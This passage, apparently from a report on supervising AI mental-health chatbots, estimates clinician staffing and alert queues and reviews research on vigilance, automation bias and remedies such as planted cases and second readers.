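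An hour may therefore be too short. In an online supplement to the article, Bauer and colleagues allow two hours of meeting time a week for 75 to 100 patients, twice the AIMS Center's figure, and that is for experienced teams with straightforward patients. They suggest that complex caseloads may need double that time. The recommendations differ even though three of the article's four authors work at the University of Washington, where the AIMS Center is based. Nobody appears to have tested which figure is right.

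Teams with more time may still not discuss every patient. In *Costs of implementing and sustaining enhanced collaborative care programs involving community partners*, Hoeft, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) studied seven Californian programmes for depressed people aged 65 and over. Six discussed 39 to 65 per cent of their patients with the psychiatric consultant at least once. The seventh discussed all its patients, but it had enrolled only 11.

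Some of the others may have been recovering and not needed discussion, and Hoeft and colleagues do not report whether they did worse. But the six programmes were also small, with between 24 and 75 patients each over the whole project, so an overloaded psychiatrist is an unlikely explanation. At one site, the consultant's time cost only $47 in the month the researchers examined, because the weekly reviews were short for half the month and a holiday took up the rest. A ratio of patients to consultants would not have revealed either problem.

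### Calculating the hours for an AI service

A chatbot has no care manager to choose cases, so its supervisors' workload depends on what the software sends them and how much else they agree to check. The hours needed each month are:

supervisor hours = (alerts × minutes per alert + sampled conversations × minutes per review) ÷ 60 + hours for scheduled reviews + hours for follow-up

Suppose a service has 20,000 users who hold 100,000 conversations a month, of which 500 involve a crisis. The table uses the three detector settings from the earlier false-alert example. It assumes a clinician needs 10 minutes to assess each alert and 30 minutes to follow up each real crisis. Clinicians also read 3,000 sampled conversations at five minutes each and review 1,000 users who are not improving at six minutes each, the middle of the range Bauer and colleagues give.

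| Hours a month | Strict detector | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing alerts | 92 | 407 | 1,740 |
| Reading the sample | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Scheduled reviews | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Following up crises | 175 | 225 | 245 |
| Total | 617 | 982 | 2,335 |
| Full-time clinicians, at 130 hours each | 4.7 | 7.6 | 18.0 |
| Users per clinician | 4,200 | 2,600 | 1,100 |

Every column has the same users with the same problems, and only the detector's threshold differs. Changing the threshold alters the number of users one clinician can cover almost fourfold. A clinician can cover the most users with the strict detector because it misses 150 crises, which then take up none of the clinician's time. A regulator who saw only the last row would therefore learn very little about safety.

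The inputs are guesses, and a service should replace them with its own measurements as soon as it has some. The time spent on each alert matters most. If each alert in the middle column took a clinician 20 minutes instead of 10, the service would need about three more clinicians.

The formula also leaves out the hours needed to keep one clinician on duty at all times. That takes 168 hours a week, or about 722 a month, which is the work of five or six people at 130 hours each. A service needs those people whether it has 500 users or 5,000. Small services could share a night team or use clinicians on call at home, but an on-call clinician has to wake up, log in and read the case before helping anyone.

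### What it would take to read everything

The same arithmetic gives the number of reviewers needed to read every conversation. Scult and colleagues describe 352,649 Grow Therapy conversations over ten months. At an assumed five minutes each, reading them all would take about 29,400 hours, or 2,940 a month, which would require 23 full-time reviewers working 130 hours a month each. If the average conversation took two minutes to read, the company would need about nine reviewers, and if it took ten, about 45.

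Twenty-three reviewers is a large team, but a possible one for a company with a network of more than 25,000 clinicians. Over half of them have at least one client who uses the coach. If each of these clinicians read their own clients' conversations, they would average at most 28 conversations each in ten months, or about 14 minutes of reading a month. The total work would be the same, and some would have far more of it than others, but they would be reading about people they know.

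Scult and colleagues argue that reviewing every output is infeasible at the scale needed. Their figures support this for an AI coach that has to wait for approval before each reply, and for services much larger than theirs. The figures are less convincing as an argument against reading every reply after it is sent. Their warning that reviewers' attention flags is a stronger objection to that.

The coach averaged about 48 conversations an hour, so keeping up with them as they came in would take four people reading at all times. The team would still fall behind whenever use rose above the average.

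### Why averages hide long waits

A team can have enough staff hours and still leave people waiting. Suppose one clinician needs an average of 10 minutes per alert and can handle six an hour. If an average of three alerts arrive each hour, the clinician is free half the time, and users wait an average of 10 minutes before the clinician starts on their alert. If the average rises to five and a half an hour, the clinician can still handle more alerts than arrive, but the average wait is 110 minutes.

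This comes from the simplest model of a queue, in which alerts arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and handling times vary randomly around an average of 10 minutes. One clinician takes the alerts in the order they arrive, and no alert drops out. The average wait in hours is the share of time the clinician is busy, divided by the spare capacity in alerts per hour. At three alerts an hour, the average wait is 0.5 divided by 3, or about 0.17 hours (10 minutes). At five and a half, it is 0.917 divided by 0.5, or 1.83 hours.

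| Alerts an hour | Clinician's time left free | Average wait | Alerts that wait more than an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes | 2% |
| 4 | 33% | 20 minutes | 9% |
| 5 | 17% | 50 minutes | 31% |
| 5.5 | 8% | 110 minutes | 56% |

Waits grow because alerts bunch together. A clinician who is free half the time soon clears a cluster of four, but one who is free 8 per cent of the time is still working on it when the next cluster arrives. At six alerts an hour or more, the queue keeps getting longer.

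The bottom row describes a service that has run at that rate for days, so a clinician who began a shift with an empty queue would do better for the first few hours. In other respects the model is too optimistic. Distress varies with the time of day. An average of three alerts an hour is 72 a day, but if half of them arrive between ten at night and four in the morning, the night clinician gets six an hour and can't keep up. Alerts from an AI system also may not be independent, because a faulty update could upset many users on the same evening.

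Adding staff cuts waiting time by far more than it cuts the number of users per clinician. If a second clinician shares the queue of five and a half alerts an hour, the number of users per clinician halves, but the average wait drops from 110 minutes to under three. Pooling queues also shortens waits, even with the same number of users per clinician. When two clinicians each have a separate queue of five and a half alerts an hour, users wait an average of 110 minutes, but if the clinicians combine their queues, the average wait is about 53 minutes.

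Sorting alerts by urgency takes fewer resources than either option. If one alert in five is urgent and the clinician always takes those next, urgent users wait about 11 minutes even at five and a half alerts an hour, while everyone else waits about two and a quarter hours. But this works only if the software correctly identifies urgent alerts, and an urgent user wrongly put in the slow queue would wait longer than they would without sorting.

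Collaborative care consultants were not meant to provide this kind of cover. Under the sample job description in the AIMS Center's *Psychiatric Consultant*, they should return ordinary calls within one business day and urgent calls within an hour, "if available".

### Anaesthetists and heart monitors

Researchers have studied what happens in hospitals when one person watches over several patients who may need help at the same moment. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) used the records of 578,815 adults who had major surgery at 23 American hospitals. The researchers calculated how many overlapping operations each patient's anaesthetist was covering and matched patients with similar health, procedures and hospitals.

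When the anaesthetist covered more than one and up to two operations, 5.06 per cent of patients died within 30 days or had a major complication. This rose to 5.25 per cent for two to three operations and 5.75 per cent for three to four. After adjustment, the odds were 15 per cent higher with three to four operations than with one to two (confidence interval 9 to 21 per cent). In absolute terms, that is about seven more deaths or major complications per 1,000 patients, a small difference that would affect many people across a health system.

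Hospitals did not assign these ratios at random. Matching can't remove every difference between a day when an anaesthetist has two operations and a day when a stretched department has to give them four. Surgeons and nurses may also be busier on the stretched days.

Overlap could do harm by itself because two patients may need the anaesthetist at once. Suppose each operation needs the anaesthetist in person a tenth of the time. When one patient needs them, the chance that another does too is 10 per cent with two operations and 27 per cent with four. A clinician with two crisis alerts at once faces the same problem, except that an anaesthetist can usually call a colleague from down the corridor.

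*Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry*, a randomised experiment from 2015, studied a task closer to monitoring a chatbot, because its participants watched screens. Researchers randomly assigned 42 technicians and nurses to monitor the heart rhythms of 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. They also logged events and made phone calls, as they would at work. At some point, one simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills within minutes without treatment.

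The more patients people monitored, the longer they took to report an emergency. Those with 48 patients failed to respond within 20 seconds significantly more often than any other group, and also did worse on routine tasks. The researchers assigned the loads at random, so the extra patients very likely caused the delays. But each group had only eight or nine people, and each person faced only one emergency in a laboratory, so the experiment is weak evidence that 40 patients is safe and 48 is not.

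Covering more users will probably strain clinicians who supervise AI too, since their attention is limited in any task. But the specific numbers in these studies don't apply to AI supervision, because they depend on how often each patient needs something and how quickly. The studies describe strain at four operations, 25 people with early psychosis and 48 heart monitors.

### What to count instead of users

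The number of patients is a reasonable measure of a care manager's work because each patient gets three or four contacts a month. Chatbot use varies much more, since one person may open the app once while another talks to it for two hours every night. A tiny fraction of users may create most of the work, and a company can improve its ratio of users to supervisors by signing up thousands of people who hardly use the service.

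Alerts per hour is a better measure, provided that the service reports its busiest hours as well as its average. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue saves lives* describes a central unit that monitored 99,048 patients over 13 months and sent 410,534 notifications to nursing units. That is about 43 notifications an hour around the clock, or one every 83 seconds. A manager needs this hourly figure to plan a shift, because the average of about four notifications per patient makes the workload look light.

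Minutes per alert should run from when a clinician opens the alert until the case is safe to leave, including phone calls, notes and any second attempt to reach the user. A service that counts only the time to click "reviewed" will greatly underestimate how many people it needs. The slowest alerts need separate attention because a single call with a suicidal user can take an hour and delay everyone waiting.

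The share of time a team has free affects whether it can handle several cases that arrive close together. In the example above, a clinician who is free 17 per cent of the time leaves nearly a third of users waiting more than an hour, so the service would miss OpenAI's one-hour target for human review. A larger team can safely run with less free time per person because its members cover for one another. The right share therefore depends on the team's size and how long users can wait.

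Clinicians' free time is hard to justify because it looks like waste. They can use some of it to read sampled conversations and stop when an alert arrives. Other duties are harder to interrupt, and the AIMS Center warns that care managers with many such duties often fall behind on their caseloads.

The supplement by Bauer and colleagues gives an example of a psychiatrist who worked about four hours a week, a tenth of a full-time post, for a programme of 40 patients. That is more than two and a half times as much time per patient as the AIMS Center recommends. He also offered one direct appointment a week, and family doctors began promising their patients that he would see them. He was soon booked four months ahead. To make room for the most complex patients, he halved the number of caseload reviews. Soon most of the 40 patients had not had a recent review, and fewer were getting better.

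## Why supervisors miss errors, and what helps

A supervisor with enough time can open the right conversation and still overlook what is wrong with it. The remedy depends on the cause. A break helps a tired reader but not a rested one who trusts the AI's summary. Most of the research concerns radar screens, X-rays and written medical cases. None of the studies below tested people who supervise a therapy chatbot, so their results are evidence of what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it would in such a service.

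### Long watches and rare problems

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task, which he described in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948). People watched a pointer take one small step a second round a blank clock face and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. Over a two-hour session, they missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent in each later half-hour.

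The closest equivalent in AI oversight is watching chats live and waiting for a reason to step in. The doctors who watched AMIE's 100 chats never stepped in. Reading transcripts is less monotonous, because readers set their own pace and every conversation is different. Radiologists also set their own pace when they read mammograms. In a trial covering nearly 1.2 million women, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) found no decline in the cancers radiologists detected as they worked through a batch. The batches averaged only about 32 women, so the result may not hold for a full day's reading. But a service shouldn't assume that its reviewers will become less accurate after half an hour just because Mackworth's volunteers did.

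Even a fresh reader can miss a problem when such problems are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report something.

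Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) by slipping mammograms that showed cancer into the ordinary work of a screening service, where fewer than 1 woman in 100 had the disease. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers, compared with 12 per cent when they read the same mammograms in a set where half showed cancer.

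If a clinician misses 30 per cent of failures because they are so rare, a service needs to review about 4,300 conversations, rather than 3,000, to find a 1-in-1,000 failure. A test in which half the transcripts contain a harmful reply would also overstate how well reviewers would perform at work.

### Trust in a system that usually works

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993). Volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed to correct a fault. The volunteers caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept changing. Volunteers whose only job was to monitor the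 gauges did well in both cases.

Automation bias means relying on a system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of one's own judgement. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias both come from how people divide their attention. Complacent people turn their attention to other tasks that seem to need it more. In automation bias, people attend to the advice but give too little weight to everything else, and may look at contrary evidence without taking it in. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, notes that according to this account, people skip independent checks most often when they have a lot to think about.

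Each uneventful day also makes checking seem less necessary to a supervisor. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions to be careful reliably prevent them. If a company gives a therapist 500 users to supervise on top of a full clinic, a reminder to stay alert is therefore unlikely to be enough. Nobody can examine everything, so some reduction in checking is sensible, but it is dangerous when supervisors don't know how often the system fails.

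When an AI fails to flag a problem, the people checking its work can become more likely to miss it too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a small breast-screening study in which ten readers from the National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent when they worked with the AI. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the figures don't show how often this happens in a clinic. But they suggest that a therapist who gets no alert about a client may read that client's chats less carefully than one who has no alert system.

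### What false alarms do to staff

Frequent false alarms have the opposite effect, because people learn to ignore the system's alerts. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995) that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If staff did the same with the earlier hypothetical detector, whose alerts were correct 18 per cent of the time, they would act on fewer than one alert in five. Clinicians who open an alert should do better than this, because they can usually read it before deciding whether to act.

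The number of alerts matters as well as their accuracy. Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017). Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder during the same visit. The study was observational, and patients who prompt many reminders may have more pressing problems, but acceptance also fell with repeated reminders about the same patient. An AI service that sends a new alert each time the same user mentions hopelessness could make its staff less likely to act on those alerts.

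A poor alarm can stay in use for years without anyone noticing. The Epic Sepsis Model was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals used it before independent researchers checked it. Sánchez reports that in 38,455 hospital stays the model caught a third of sepsis cases, and 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Individual clinicians could not have worked out either figure because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

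No alert threshold solves both the problem of staff dismissing alerts and the problem of staff trusting the absence of one. Staff take alerts from a strict detector seriously, but they are also more likely to assume that a patient is safe when it raises no alert. Loosening the threshold leaves fewer crises unflagged but gives staff more reason to dismiss the alerts.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

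The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

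Training in AI may not be enough either. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, carried out in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT advice, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants chose to use the advice.

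Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those offered the flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since half the cases had no planted error, the gap on the other half was probably closer to 28 points. Some of the gap may reflect the loss of useful help rather than harm from flawed advice, because the comparison group had good advice and no group worked without AI. As Sánchez points out, all the physicians had been trained, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

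Wrong advice is also harmful when physicians have already formed a view. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, saw an AI system's answer with links to its sources, judged whether those sources supported it, and could then change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

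Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases (64.6 per cent) where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. They did so in 23 of 25 cases (92 per cent) when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35 per cent) when they thought at least one did.

The citation may not have caused the change, because the study did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have been more inclined to see support for it, although the researchers told them to judge the answer and its support separately. Paying attention to citations was also reasonable, since they were usually a good guide, but that makes them hard to disregard in the few cases where they mislead. By a majority vote of the physicians who rated each question, the AI was right 92.9 per cent of the time when a source supported its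 answer and 65.8 per cent when none did.

In the study closest to supervising a chatbot, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90 per cent considered the drafts trustworthy and 75 per cent thought them safe to use.

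Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, and that they sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. Many physicians must therefore have edited a draft but left the error in. A company that treats edits as proof of review would have counted these drafts as successfully reviewed.

Clinicians deferred to machines before generative AI existed. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and some patients received drugs they did not need. Physicians also defer to human experts. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

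### Evidence that AI does little harm, or that clinicians trust it too little

Other results are much more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each judged 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart, giving 5,264 matched pairs of judgements. With AI, accuracy rose from 83.2 to 91.7 per cent, and the pathologists agreed with one another more often. Harmful adoption of wrong AI output reportedly occurred in about 0.2 per cent of observations.

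The MASAI trial in Sweden was much larger and tracked patients' outcomes. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. Sánchez reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent less reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those that readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76). This rate should have risen if complacency was causing many additional misses.

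Clinicians can also make worse decisions by ignoring good advice from AI. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) asked 101 American physicians to write treatment plans for real cases that other doctors had referred to specialists. The physicians did better with AI, but they often left out valuable recommendations it had made, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians failed to adopt the AI's correct answer in 61 cases where their own was wrong, and abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in at most 17. These counts don't measure how much harm each mistake would do, but they suggest that making clinicians suspicious of all AI advice would be a poor way to protect them from its errors.

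### Why the rates differ

Much of the gap between these studies comes from their different denominators. The physicians in the dermatology study gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI could have misled them, or 35 per cent. Those 17 cases are 2.3 per cent of all 736 decisions. The pathology trial's 0.2 per cent is also a share of all observations, so it should be compared with the 2.3 per cent.

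We can't tell from the 0.2 per cent figure how well the pathologists resisted wrong advice unless we also know how often they received it. Suppose the AI was wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and the pathologists alone would have been right in four fifths of those. The AI could then have misled them in 4 per cent of cases, so if they adopted its error in 0.2 per cent, they followed its wrong advice 1 time in 20. If the AI was wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, the same figure would mean they followed it 1 time in 4.

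Researchers who plant errors also use far more of them than a good system would make. The mammogram experiment planted errors in 12 of 40 suggestions, and the message study in 4 of 18 drafts. This inflates the total number of mistakes, but it may also make reviewers more likely to catch each one, because people who keep finding errors have a reason to look harder. Reviewers of a chatbot that errs once in 2,000 replies have almost no such reason. They would let through fewer errors overall than Biro's physicians did, but could well miss a larger share.

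How much effort checking takes also matters. A pathologist can look at the slide again, but a physician who doubts a drafted message has to open the patient's record, and a diagnosis written in fluent prose may take as much work to check as to make. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation that also found more senior trainees far less susceptible (odds ratio 0.09), though it included only about 20 of these trainees.

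For these reasons, supervising a therapy chatbot is probably more like the task in the message study than the one in the pathology trial. The chatbot's replies are fluent and mostly harmless, and its mistake is often a question it failed to ask. The supervisor has no slide to re-examine, and the user, the only person who could settle whether they were in danger, may have closed the app.

### Loss of skill

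Supervisors may also become worse at the work the AI has taken over. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. According to Sánchez, the share in which they found at least one such growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent across 1,443 examinations.

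The doctors may have come to rely on the software to direct their attention. But the study compared two three-month periods with no control group, so the season or a change in patients could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors found more while using the software and did no worse after losing it.

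The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to, because both are compatible with a moderate loss. The adjusted odds ratio in Poland was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89), and the unadjusted ratio for the experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest growths, which doctors might be the first to overlook. In a study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that those who trained with AI did better later.

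Mental health supervisors could plausibly lose skills by relying on AI, but this has not been measured. A therapist who spends years reading AI summaries may get less practice at noticing a hesitation or an odd phrase in a conversation. Sánchez proposes that health services periodically test how well clinicians perform without AI. Such tests would reveal any decline, but they have not been shown to prevent it.

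### Judging the case before seeing the AI's view

An obvious way to limit automation bias is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see the AI's opinion either before or after making their own assessment of difficult diagnostic cases. Those who saw it before scored 85 per cent and those who saw it after scored 82 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant (interval from 1.7 points in favour of seeing it after to 7.6 points in favour of seeing it before). Both groups did better than physicians with only conventional resources, who scored 75 per cent.

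For the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first did better by 8.9 points. That makes sense when the AI is good, since the AI alone scored about as high as either group. The trial did not plant errors, so it doesn't show whether judging first protects clinicians from bad advice. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study judged first and still gave up a third of the right answers that the AI contradicted. Judging first evidently doesn't fully protect clinicians, though these physicians might have done worse without it.

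The order can also affect the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of AI models by giving them a clinician's reasoning about published hospital cases. The models moved towards the clinician's view even though they were instructed to do their own analysis. When the clinician had left out the correct diagnosis, the models became less likely to include it, by 5.4 points on average and by almost 30 for GPT-4o, an older model. The best recent models hardly changed.

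A clinician who gives the AI an opinion and asks it to comment may therefore get the same opinion back, which looks like independent agreement. Lopez and colleagues told three models that the clinician was uncertain, and this recovered the lost accuracy in all three. A simpler precaution is for the AI to finish its assessment before it receives the clinician's.

In a service that supervises a chatbot, software has usually scored a conversation before anyone reads it. The review screen could easily hide that score until the clinician has entered their own. This would add a few seconds to each review, and disagreements between the two scores would show where either the clinician or the software needs attention.

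### Explanations

Explanations, which should help clinicians spot flaws in an AI's reasoning, have had mostly disappointing results. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. They also cite work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though many of the explanations contained errors.

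An AI system's explanation can be persuasive without reflecting how the system reached its answer. Sánchez notes that many explanations are approximations calculated afterwards, and that different methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. Evidence that a clinician can check quickly is likely to be more useful. For example, if an alert links to the exact message where a user mentioned pills, the clinician can judge the message directly. A paragraph on why the model rated the risk as moderate mostly gives the clinician more AI text to take on trust.

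### Planted cases, random cases and short shifts

Airports have long used planted cases. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then displays a message telling the screener that it was a test. This makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback and measures how many they miss. Feedback also helped in Mackworth's experiments, where people who were told after each double step whether they had caught it maintained their performance.

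Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 conversations, one of which contains a harmful reply. If the service adds 50 realistic fake conversations with harmful replies, about 1 conversation in 20 will contain something to find. If the reviewer misses 15 of the fakes, the estimated miss rate is 30 per cent, though the true rate probably lies between 18 and 45 per cent. None of the clinical studies here tested whether planted cases help people supervise AI. Planted cases also take time to read and have to be convincing, because reviewers who can recognise them will only learn to spot tests. The service must make sure that no fake crisis delays the response to a real one.

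Mixing random unflagged conversations in with flagged ones is meant to stop reviewers from treating a flag as proof of a crisis, or the lack of one as reassurance. Reviewers shouldn't know which conversations were flagged. Grow Therapy's clinicians read some unflagged conversations, but nobody appears to have tested whether the practice makes reviewers more attentive. It could even make them miss more crises, because people miss more targets when targets are rarer. If 18 of 100 alerts are real and the service adds 100 unflagged conversations, only about 9 per cent of the 200 conversations will contain a crisis. Adding planted cases as well would offset this.

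Of the possible remedies, short shifts have the oldest evidence. In Mackworth's experiments, performance did not decline when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Rotation is a sensible precaution for live monitoring, though no trial has tested it with people supervising chatbots. It should help less with reading transcripts, since the breast screening trial found no decline in readers' performance. Short shifts also don't address misplaced trust or the rarity of errors, both of which affect a reader from the first conversation of the day.

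### A second reader

A second reader helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. The message study allows a rough estimate of the benefit. If 13 of 20 physicians missed an error, the chance that two picked at random would both miss it is 41 per cent. If 15 missed it, the chance is 55 per cent. A second reader would therefore have doubled the work and cut the share of errors that got through from 65–75 per cent to 41–55 per cent.

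This assumes that the second physician doesn't know the first has approved the draft. Parasuraman and Manzey found that teams are also prone to automation bias, and a colleague's signature can give the second physician another reason not to check. If each physician expects the other to be careful, two could catch few more errors than one.

MASAI tested a less labor-intensive arrangement, in which AI sorted mammograms by risk. Most went to one radiologist, and those with the highest risk scores went to two. It is the best tested of these countermeasures, but the radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the images, so the trial did not isolate the effect of the second reader. A mental health service could similarly reserve second readers for conversations with possible suicidal thoughts or psychosis. This would depend on accurate sorting, and a user whose delusions sound cheerful might never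 reach either reader.

### Does caseload review avoid the problem?

In collaborative care, the psychiatric consultant discusses selected patients at a weekly review and has to decide what to recommend for each of them, rather than watching a screen for something to go wrong. This probably avoids some of the problems above. An hour of conversation is short and varied, so attention has less chance to fade. Problems are common among the patients discussed, because the registry picks out those who are not improving. A patient whose PHQ-9 score has stayed at 18 is seldom a false alarm.

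This inference is plausible, but no study described here compared caseload review with continuous monitoring or counted how many errors consultants miss in either. Having to make a decision also doesn't guarantee a good one, since the doctors who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses worsened more of them than they improved.

Caseload review offers much less protection against misplaced trust. The consultant usually hears about a patient from the care manager, and physicians seem to follow wrong advice from people about as readily as from AI. If a chatbot takes the care manager's place and leaves a remark about suicide out of its summary, the consultant may make a careful decision about the wrong problem. The meeting also doesn't help patients whom nobody selects for review, such as one who stops answering the phone after a good score, as Mina did.

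Researchers could use simulated patients to test which kinds of errors clinicians are good at finding when they monitor conversations and when they review caseloads. Two groups of clinicians would get the same number of hours and the same 80 cases, including some with faulty summaries or harmful replies. One group would monitor conversations and respond to alerts, and the other would hold caseload reviews. Researchers would then compare the errors each group caught. A third group could use both methods.

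To cover the weak points of caseload review, a service could show the consultant the patient's own questionnaire answers before the consultant hears the AI's summary. Each meeting could also include one patient chosen at random from those the registry had not flagged, with the full transcript available.
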